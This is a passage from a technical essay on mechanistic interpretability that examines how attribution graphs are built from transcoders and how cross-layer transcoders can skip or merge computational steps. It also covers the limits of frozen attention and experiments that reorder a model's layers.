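Using neurons as the units removes one of the analyst's choices, because there is no map to train and so no risk that a trained map, rather than the network, produces the result. It also gives every node a fixed layer. But the analyst still has to decide which activations are too weak to include, how to describe each neuron, and how to handle the residual stream.

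The analyst also has to group neurons into steps. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. So a step such as "Texas" is probably a set of neurons, perhaps from several layers, and the analyst decides which ones belong to it. In the network with s, t and c, moving s from one group to another reversed the order even though every unit was a native neuron. If the analyst lists the members of each group, readers can at least check whether the order stays the same when a doubtful neuron is moved to another group.

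## Circuit tracing: how an attribution graph gets its arrows

The chain Dallas → Texas → Austin came from an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and ultimately the answer on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain how to draw one in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They calculate the arrows much as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda did in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). The procedure has eight steps, and nearly all of them affect the order shown in the finished diagram.

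### Training a substitute

The work starts with a cross-layer transcoder, which is a substitute for all of the network's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, the features' activations a(l) and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ(l) are

a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l)),

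ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l).

E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises active features, so only a small fraction are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on a typical token. Its reconstruction error is 21.7%.

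This step determines which nodes the graph can contain. Training compares only layer outputs, so even a perfect match would not show that the transcoder computes them the way the network does. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds that such substitutes are much wider than the layers they replace and can perform computations that the original architecture cannot.

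Retraining a transcoder also changes many of the graph's nodes. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained a transcoder twice and looked for features that appeared in both runs. Of 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those corresponded to single neurons. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match. An unmatched feature might still reflect something real, since two runs could divide the same concept differently.

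The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer research model, using prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. The two models agreed on the most likely next token 50% of the time. Small errors build up because those in early layers distort the input to later ones.

### Making the copy exact on one prompt

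To study a particular prompt, the researchers run the original network on it and record the difference between each reconstruction and the true MLP output. They add these differences to the copy as fixed error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token attends to each earlier one) and the denominators that layers use to rescale their inputs, using the values from that run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

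This exact match is not evidence that the copy and the original model use the same steps. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. Suppose an MLP layer outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 7, so the error term is 3. If a change to the prompt lowers the MLP's output to 4 and the transcoder's to 2, the copy still adds 3 and gets 5 instead of 4.

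Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so tracing backwards stops at them. In one example, Haiku refused a disguised request for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. A chain that seems to start halfway through the network may therefore start there only because the transcoder failed to capture the earlier steps.

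Researchers measure this gap with the replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that avoids error nodes. One of the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative scored 0.61. But a higher score does not always mean a more accurate substitute. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four types of transcoder on 100 prompts, and the type with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. It had more features active on each token, which created more paths around the error nodes.

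### Arrows that add up

The arrow from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t).

Here aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t), the virtual weight, is how much one unit of that activation adds to the target's input. To find it, we follow what the source writes at each layer through the frozen network to the target and add up the results:

w(s→t) = Σₗ Dₛ(l)ᵀ J(l→t) Eₜ.

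Dₛ(l) is what the source writes at layer l, Eₜ is the direction the target reads, and J(l→t) is the combined effect of the residual stream and the frozen attention heads between layer l and the target. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. Other arrows represent the routes that pass through other features.

Arrows run only from earlier layers to later ones, and never to an earlier token, so the graph always agrees with the wiring order and cannot contain a loop. Because the construction guarantees this agreement, the agreement is not evidence for any particular functional order.

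Each arrow implicitly uses zero as the baseline for the source's activation. Zero is a more natural choice here than it was for Yavuz's steadily active neurons, because most features are inactive on most inputs.

The arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold, because Ameisen and colleagues designed the local replacement model to be linear between features. The transcoder bridges the nonlinear part of each MLP layer, and freezing removes the other nonlinearities. An advantage of this sum is that the analyst does not have to choose a path.

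But the method avoids the choice partly by holding some causes fixed. An attention head's output from a token is the product of the information it takes from that token (x₁) and how much it attends to it (x₂). Freezing the attention is like starting the product x₁x₂ from the baseline (0, 1), so all the credit goes to the information and none to whatever directed the attention.

Features still respond nonlinearly even though the arrows are linear, because each feature has a threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 1.5 from a Texas feature and 1.5 from a capital feature. The table shows its activation for two possible thresholds.

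| Threshold | Both sources active | Texas removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the feature behaves like a sum with a threshold of 1. With a threshold of 2, it behaves like an AND gate and activates only when both sources are active. The arrows have the same weights in both cases.

### Cutting the graph down to a story

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the weights and rescale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the weights along each route and add up all the routes. If A is the matrix of rescaled weights, the total influence of each node on each other node is

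B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

For example, if Dallas supplies half of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 40% of the input to the answer, this route has an influence of 0.2. The calculation assumes that influence carries along a chain, which failed in Mueller's story of the boulder and the hiker. Because it also ignores signs, a feature that suppresses the answer can rank as highly as one that promotes it.

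By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows that account for about 98% of what remains. They describe these thresholds as arbitrary, chosen to keep important paths while making the graph small enough to read. The table shows how the node threshold affects the graph for a made-up acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, with removed nodes counted as errors.

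| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning can remove a parallel route of many weak steps and leave a single strong chain that looks like the whole explanation, though it does not reverse any arrows.

The researchers then combine related features into "supernodes" by hand. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different ways. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym, so the researchers group all three into one supernode. Some grouping is hard to avoid, because features are often narrower than the steps that interest researchers. For example, Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve.

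Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping "inherently somewhat subjective" and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense. Moving one unit between groups can reverse an arrow, as it did in the network with units s, t and c. The simplified diagrams also leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that detect a maths problem.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. For each unit, it calculates which words in the prompt drive the unit and which outputs the unit promotes, then groups units with similar profiles. A person still chooses the number of groups. Using neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, it reproduces the earlier finding that a model goes from city to state and then from state to capital. This is good evidence that the two-step pattern does not depend on one team's hand-made groups or one kind of unit.

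### Testing the arrows by steering

So far, every arrow describes the copy. *Circuit Tracing* uses the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the original network's responses to changes match the copy's. This has to be tested in the original network. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, explains that an experiment in the copy would agree with the graph by definition.

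Ameisen and colleagues usually steer a supernode by giving its features the negative of their normal activations. One of their graphs explains why the 18-layer model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It shows two parallel routes, one from the player's name and one from the word "sport". Suppressing the supernode on either route strongly affected the answer but affected the other route's supernode much less, as expected if neither route depends on the other.

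A graph for 36 + 59 in Haiku also shows parallel routes, with one working out the last digit and others estimating the size of the total. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, as it would if it kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

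Some of these tests can hardly fail. During an intervention, the researchers freeze attention patterns and hold the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers at precalculated values. The experiment then measures almost the same thing as a direct arrow, and *Circuit Tracing* says such arrows are "nearly forced to be confirmed". If the range ends at the target feature's own layer, confirmation is guaranteed. For a chain from A to B to C, the informative test is therefore to suppress A and measure the effect on C.

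The researchers also usually try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. This can show that a group of features can influence the answer, but it makes the effect look stronger than it would with a typical range. They also vary the strength of the intervention. One acronym supernode had little effect at the usual strength but a clear effect at five times that strength.

In a broader check on 20 prompts, they removed every feature in the graph one at a time and measured the change in later features. The graph's influence scores and the measured changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean they ranked the pairs of features identically. This is fairly strong support for the ranking, though the comparison ignores whether each effect was positive or negative.

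Another check compared how the copy and the original responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew substantially over later layers, so claims about nearby steps have better support than claims about how the start of a long chain affects its end.

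*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) used interventions to test the 40 strongest arrows between layers in each of its graphs, which cover whole conversations. The sign of the arrow matched the sign of the measured effect almost 100% of the time. The correlation between arrow size and effect size fell as conversations got longer, probably because longer conversations involve more of the nonlinear effects that the arrows leave out.

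### What frozen attention hides

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has arrows from "Sally" features on the earlier name to the answer. These arrows are correct, but they don't explain the interesting part, which is why the model took information from "Sally" and not from another word. Earlier research on small transformers suggests that an attention head attends to a token that previously came after "Aunt". The graph leaves this out because the attention is frozen.

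The same problem arises when the model is asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options but omits the step in which the model identifies 1945 as correct. Steering experiments would not reveal that step either, because they keep attention frozen. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases where attention is central.

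Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recovered some of these steps. A head decides how much one position attends to another by combining the features at both positions into a score:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (qᵢᵀ W kⱼ).

The features with activations aᵢ and directions qᵢ are at the position doing the attending, and those with activations bⱼ and directions kⱼ are at the position it might attend to. W contains the head's weights. The full formula also has bias and error terms. Each term is a product, and Kamath and colleagues credit it to the pair of features jointly, so they do not need a convention for splitting it between them.

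They also calculate which attention heads carry each arrow. The number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so they use features from every layer and draw arrows only between neighbouring layers. These features come from sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into features without replacing its computation. The disadvantage is that arrows through MLP layers are no longer linear.

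For Aunt Sally, the new graph shows two earlier steps. One set of heads carries information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it produces features for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because it has these features. When the researchers removed the features only from the part of these later heads that determines where they attend, the model gave generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

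In the multiple-choice question, "correct answer" features on the 1945 option attract the attention of the heads that select the answer. Moving those features to another option confirmed their role. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applied the method to 129 two-option questions and also found that attention to the correct option was crucial to the model's choice. But error nodes obscure part of how Haiku recognises 1945 as correct.

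Kamath and colleagues also found an order they had not expected. When a model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads responds if the object and the property match, and another responds if they do not. Replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with "yellow". If they had simply read their own expectations into the graph, they would probably have reported that recall step.

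The names for these steps may still be too narrow. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one of the answer-selecting heads on ordinary text and found that none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, and choosing an answer is one case of that.

The method also explains attention scores better than attention weights. A head converts its scores into weights that add up to 1, so a token's weight can rise because another token's score fell. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such effects by hand.

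Two other approaches change the model that researchers trace. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaces the attention layers with sparse units too, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs of this kind for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. This brings attention into the graph but replaces still more of the original model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains the network so that most of its attention connections have no effect. In ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attention's contribution took 16.1 times as many pairs of positions in ordinary GPT-2 as in the retrained network. However, the simpler chain describes the retrained network, and the original may work differently.

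### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

An attribution graph would not be a full explanation even if it included every attention step. It records only how strongly one node influenced another on a given input. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish it from a computational graph, which contains the functions that turn each node's inputs into its output, so anyone could use it to calculate the network's answer. The two "say Austin" features in the earlier table have identical arrows but different functions, so a reader cannot predict from the arrows what happens when Texas is removed.

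An arrow's strength can also be wrong when researchers estimate it from gradients. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two tokens, and one feature gives the first token a score of 10 while the second token's score is 0. The head puts 99.995% of its attention on the first token. The attention hardly responds to small changes in the score, so the estimated effect of removing the feature is a drop of only about 0.05 percentage points. Removing the feature actually makes the scores equal and lowers the attention to 50%.

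Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their graphs are attribution graphs with the same limitations, but they build them from parts of the network's weights instead of training a substitute for its layers. They also want explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole network. They show that matching the output is not enough for this, because someone could invent a separate part for every training example, each giving the right output for that example alone. Those parts would match the network on all of the training examples but reveal nothing about how it works.

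They rule this out by requiring that any combination of the parts an input does not need can be removed without changing the output. Their decomposition of a small, 67-million-parameter language model only partly meets this requirement. The harmful combination found by a 20-step search changed the model's predictions moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83), but the one found by a 320-step search changed them drastically (40.2).

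### Graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs to generate hypotheses, such as "feature A activates feature B, which makes this word more likely", and then test those by intervention. They do not claim that a graph is a finished account of the network. This is a reasonable defence, because a hypothesis can be worth testing even if it comes from an imperfect copy. Finding two parallel routes among millions of features would be very hard without such a guide, and the experiments on basketball and addition mostly supported the graphs.

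The defence covers only the parts of a graph that someone has tested in ways that could have failed. It is strongest for effects two or more steps away from an intervention whose layer and strength were chosen beforehand. It is much weaker for a direct arrow that the experimental set-up almost guarantees, and for the thousands of arrows in the same graph that nobody has tested.

Testing arrows also cannot show that the graph is complete. In the first Aunt Sally graph, the arrow from "Sally" to the answer was real, and confirming it would not have revealed the heads that matched one "Aunt" with the other.

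## When tracing removes steps from the computation

Pruning and frozen attention leave steps out of an attribution graph, but steps can also disappear earlier, when researchers train the transcoder. Because the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to later layers, a single early feature can supply a result that the network computes in two stages, and the graph then shows one arrow instead of two. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) is less able to do this because each of its features writes to only one layer. Lange, Goldstein and colleagues argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) that the usual training method rewards CLTs for skipping steps.

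### Why shortcuts are cheap

CLT training penalises active features. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature with activation a adds

λ tanh(c‖W‖a)

to the penalty. Here λ and c are constants that the researchers choose, and ‖W‖ is the length of one long vector that joins together everything the feature writes at every layer. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. By Pythagoras's theorem ‖W‖ is √9 = 3, while nine separate features would have a combined length of 9. The tanh function widens the gap because it levels off at 1. With λ = 1 and c × a = 1, the penalties are:

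| Active features | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One feature writing to one layer | tanh(1) = 0.76 |
| One feature writing to nine layers | tanh(3) = 0.995 |
| Nine features writing to one layer each | 9 × tanh(1) = 6.85 |

Some CLTs instead allow a fixed number of active features per token, and then writing to extra layers costs nothing.

This discount is useful because several layers in a row often strengthen the same signal, much as one large MLP layer would, and a single feature is then a fair summary of them all. But the discount is just as large when one layer computes an intermediate result and a later layer turns it into something else. A CLT that already reproduces both layers' outputs therefore gains nothing by keeping the intermediate result as a separate step.

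### A network with two known steps

To see whether this happens, Lange and colleagues built a network whose steps they knew, because they had set its weights by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so e is 1 only when a is 1 and b is −1. The neuron f is 1 only in the reverse case, and g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

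A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a per-layer transcoder (PLT), both trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced each layer's output perfectly. The PLT kept the two steps, with second-layer features that read only e, f, g and h. The CLT had no active second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is 1, then wrote both the first layer's results and the final answer. The other four handled inputs in which a pair matched.

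One layer can compute what seems to need two. The feature ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and it is 0 for the other 15 inputs. Three similar features cover the remaining cases, and the sum of all four features is the right answer for every input.

An intervention shows that the network needs both steps. Removing neuron i destroys the answer, but this shows only that the second layer writes it. A more informative test is to cut the connection between the layers, so that the second layer no longer receives e, f, g and h. Its neuron then computes ReLU(−1) = 0 for every input, so the network never answers 1. If the answer came directly from a, b, c and d, as in the CLT, the cut would make no difference.

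The CLT in effect makes the same substitution as in Woodward's example, where Z depends on Y but an equation in terms of X alone has the same solutions. The CLT's graph matches the wiring order and every output, but it represents the intermediate results as a side effect rather than as steps toward the output.

Someone who cares only about predictions might accept this as long as the shortcut also gives the right answers on new inputs, but the four-feature version above does not. If a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network's e is 2 and its output is 1, while all four shortcut features are 0. Lange replies that faithfulness requires more than good predictions on new inputs. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no input would reveal the difference. Lange's standard is better for judging a causal order,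 because people who use a graph to decide where to intervene need to know what happens when an intermediate result changes.

### Signs of skipping in language models

The evidence from GPT-2 is indirect because nobody set its weights by hand. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, the number of active features was similar across layers, even though the researchers also trained them jointly.

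They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, on several dozen prompts (their write-up gives both 60 and 45). Every layer contributed about equally to the answer with PLTs, while nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with a CLT.

A good CLT should produce some of this concentration. If a signal starts in layer 1 and persists to layer 10, a CLT can represent it once, at layer 1, and early features will then account for more of the answer. The Gemma transcoders also came from different research teams, so differences in training may have contributed.

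The pattern is weaker in a larger model. *Cross-Layer TopK* gave a CLT for Qwen3-8B a total of 360 active features per token and let training distribute them over 36 layers. Layer 16 had the most, at 14.4, and its MLP outputs were among the hardest to reproduce. But layer 3 had 13.8, more than the difficulty of reproducing its outputs warranted, and layer 36 had only 0.9 because features from earlier layers reproduced part of the last layers' outputs.

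One prompt given to Gemma-2-2B shows how much the choice of transcoder can affect an explanation. The MIT licence, a standard text attached to free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Lange and colleagues traced how the model produces "sell".

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine. One promotes any form of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. In this graph, the model seems to apply ordinary grammar and add a small memorised correction. In the CLT graph, the features that promote "sell" take input mainly from the first two layers, where features identify single words or are active on nearly everything. This looks like plain recall of a memorised text.

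The researchers then tested the verb-list features, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 other prompts. Steering against these features made the model output "selling" instead of "sell" and, in an invented licence, pushed it towards words such as "publishing" and "printing". The CLT had no corresponding features.

So the model can use a signal about verb form that is not specific to the MIT licence. It is less clear how much the signal contributes without steering, and a single missing feature could reflect a gap in one particular CLT. Lange and colleagues accept that the model might recall the licence from a lookup table, in which case the grammatical step is an artifact of the PLTs.

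### Copenhagen and Denmark

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the same trade-off when they introduced circuit tracing. For the capital-city analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path through the graph had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. The PLT graph included a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT represented all of these features with features in layer 1.

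Seven copies of one concept add little to an explanation. Merging them removes the repetition and keeps the path from breaking when the transcoder for one layer lacks a Copenhagen feature. Such a break would hide everything before the gap.

But the PLT graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two concepts strengthened each other over successive layers. The CLT moves every Copenhagen feature to layer 1, so an arrow from Denmark to Copenhagen would have to run backwards through the layers, which the graph does not allow. The mutual influence therefore appears as a one-way step from city to country. Ameisen and colleagues call this unfaithful to the extent that the original network also has the mutual influence. Suppressing Denmark partway through the network and measuring Copenhagen in later layers would test whether it does.

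The usual scores cannot show which kind of transcoder is more faithful. On the prompt where the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61, the PLT graph scored 0.37. Their completeness scores were close, at 0.80 and 0.78, so the important nodes in both graphs received about four-fifths of their input from sources other than error nodes. If each step in a path keeps 80% of the influence, two steps keep 64% and four steps keep 41%. Much of the CLT's lead may therefore come from its shorter paths, and a CLT that skipped real steps would also score higher for that reason.

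The lead is also smaller in some other models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint report from five organisations, that CLTs generally had better replacement scores than PLTs in GPT-2, even with the same number of parameters, but the PLTs were not dramatically worse.

The Dallas graph came from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The Texas step appeared in it despite any bias towards short paths, so that step is easier to trust than the direct route from Dallas to Austin, which the CLT could have created. *The Circuits Research Landscape* describes both routes in Gemma-2-2B as well, but the direct one still needs a test that holds the Texas activations fixed.

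### Memorising what the network did not

PLTs cannot skip layers in this way, but they can still misrepresent what happens inside one. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that computes absolute values. It uses two neurons for each input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

Each output depends on one input alone. A transcoder trained on random inputs discovered the same neurons. Olah then repeated one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data in one experiment. The transcoder developed an additional feature with the output

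p × ReLU(λ p·x − b),

where λ and b are learned constants and p·x is the sum of the first three inputs. This feature recognises p and produces its whole output at once. The network gives p no special treatment, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network did not. It gains by doing so because one active feature takes the place of three. Olah found that these features formed when the repetition and the pressure for sparsity were, in combination, strong enough.

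Suppose λ = 1, b = 2, and only this feature is active. At p, the feature correctly outputs 1 for each of the first three values. If we lower x₁ to 0.5, the network's first three outputs become 0.5, 1 and 1, but the feature gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. A causal graph drawn from the transcoder would show all three inputs as causes of every output.

A licence that appears word for word in many documents is the kind of repeated data that could produce such a feature. The CLT's account of the MIT licence might therefore reflect what the transcoder memorised as well as what Gemma memorised. No one has shown that this happened, but the possibility is another reason to be careful with graphs of memorised text.

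Transcoders recover much real structure in other tests. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared them with sparse autoencoders on a model whose true features were known. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true directions, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder. The paper's explanation is that a transcoder must reproduce what a layer does across many inputs, which rules out some convenient but false solutions.

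### Matching responses as well as outputs

Olah proposes training the transcoder to respond to small changes as the network does. A layer's Jacobian, the table of all its derivatives ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ, describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. For the first three inputs at p, the network's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the memorised feature's, with the constants above, has a 1 in every cell.

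Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables. Computing them in full would be very expensive, so Olah picks a random direction v and penalises

‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²,

which has the same effect on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, although some of the other features remained slightly distorted.

Olah describes this result as very preliminary and points out two difficulties. A transcoder could match the derivatives by adding barely active features with large weights, which would satisfy the penalty without improving the explanation. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because if a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian will contain small effects unrelated to that concept.

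Whether researchers detect a skipped step also depends on where they compare the derivatives. When the XOR network's answer is 1, the network and the four-feature shortcut respond identically to small changes in a, b, c and d, so a comparison from start to finish would miss the skipped step. The difference appears at the input to the second layer, where a small increase in whichever of e, f, g and h are active raises the network's output but has no effect on the output of a CLT without second-layer features.

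Measurements on language models suggest that ordinary transcoders could match the network's derivatives more closely. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders and the network in the 18-layer model used for circuit tracing. The match appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew. Their alternative replaces single features with small matrices that switch on and off. With the same number of active parts, it matched the network's derivatives substantially better, but graphs that include the matrices were more unwieldy. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond in at most 50 independent directions, whereas 50 active matrices can respond in many more. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. In late layers, the transcoders' derivatives matched the network's less well than those of a sparse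 selection of the network's own neurons did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity.

### Making it harder to skip a step

Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to. The feature that writes to nine layers would then have a length of 9 in the penalty formula, the same as nine separate features combined. They had not tested this, and one researcher's informal attempt on Qwen 3 made little difference to how activity was spread across layers. The tanh function may be part of the reason. If the new length still goes through tanh, the penalty rises only from 0.995 to almost exactly 1, while nine separate features still have a total penalty of 6.85.

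Another option is to give every layer the same number of active features, so that early layers cannot take over the work of later ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* shows that this worsens the results only slightly. With exactly ten active features in each layer of Qwen3-8B, the CLT failed to explain 27.6% of the variance, compared with 27.1% when training could distribute the features freely. The replacement score fell from 0.617 to 0.577. However, the study did not measure whether the even version skipped fewer steps. Early features could still write to every later layer, and a layer that does little might acquire features it doesn't need.

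A stricter rule would let each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. Lange and colleagues expect this to prevent the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed for training, though a CLT could still merge two steps that fall within the same five layers.

Training the whole replacement model to match the original's predictions seems less promising. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports that when a variant of PLTs was trained this way on GPT-2, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. The XOR example suggests why better predictions might not help, since its CLT already gave the right answer for every input.

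*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used a more demanding check. It trained transcoders to capture how the MLP layers of a reasoning model differ from those of the model it was built on, then replaced only some of the layers with their substitutes. This tests whether the remaining real layers can use the substitutes' intermediate states. When training included an extra term called a bridging loss, the mixed models stayed close to the original. Without it, the error in the intermediate states was still low, but the mixed models' predictions diverged much more.

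## Spread-out computation: layer order and redundant causes

A transcoder that merges two steps misrepresents a network only if the network performs those steps in sequence, which it might not. Every transformer layer reads from the same residual stream and adds to it, so ten consecutive layers could each make a small, independent contribution to the answer. In that case, no chain would describe them well. Running the layers in a different order is one way to test this.

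### Swapping the layers

Suppose the residual stream at some point is x, and the next two layers compute f and g. The normal result is

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)),

and with the layers swapped it is

x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)).

Swapping layers f and g leaves the results unchanged if neither layer responds to what the other adds. The two layers then work in parallel, even though f comes first in the network. If g depends on f's contribution, the swap removes that contribution from g's input.

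In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, and also deleted layers one at a time. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining. But moving or deleting the first layer ruined their predictions. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that a layer's presence matters more than its exact position. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the operations commute, meaning they give the same result in either order.

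Swapping neighbouring layers is a weak test of a long chain, though. If a model worked out Texas in layers 8 and 9 and Austin in layers 15 and 16, swapping 8 and 9 would still leave Texas before Austin. The accuracy figures also come from ordinary text, where many predictions may not need a chain.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged stretches of the middle layers of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. They reversed the layers, shuffled them, or ran them in parallel, giving each the same input and averaging the outputs. Performance fell gradually as they rearranged more layers, and all three rearrangements did less damage than skipping the same layers. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre one did the most damage. So the layers do different jobs, but many of those jobs do not have to happen in a fixed order.

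Running layers in parallel sharply lowered scores on arithmetic word problems, while scores on the other tests declined gradually. This may be partly because a word problem needs a long written solution, in which one mistake can spoil the answer. But scores on multiple-choice science questions also declined faster than scores on tests of common sense under most rearrangements, which supports Sun and colleagues' view that reasoning depends more on layer order.

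They also passed the averaged output back through the parallel layers several times, which recovered some of the lost performance. They attribute the recovery to layers that contribute only after others have supplied the right input, which would be a sign of functional order. But the averaging could also explain it, because averaging divides each layer's contribution by the number of layers, and repetition builds the total back up. The best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of layers, as we would expect if this were the reason.

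How well a model tolerates reordering also depends on its design and training. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared several models that each apply 24 layers in a forward pass. One was fully looped, running the same four layers six times. Another was "depth-grown", which means it began training as a shallow network and the researchers deepened it by copying middle layers. A single swap in the middle hurt the fully looped model considerably more than the depth-grown one or an ordinary transformer. A model that looped only its middle layers and had separate first and last layers tolerated swaps about as well as those two.

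### Does the first step come first?

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the order of steps a model takes to answer questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. They first discarded questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", since those may not need the intermediate step.

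Patchscopes, the method used to read an activation, copies it into a second prompt, which contains short descriptions of things such as Syria and Samsung and ends with a placeholder. If the model continues by describing John Lennon, the activation contains information about him. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, Lennon first became readable at layer 7.7 on average, at the last token of the song's title. Ono first became readable at layer 16.9, at the end of the prompt. The intermediate answer, here Lennon, came first on average in all six models tested.

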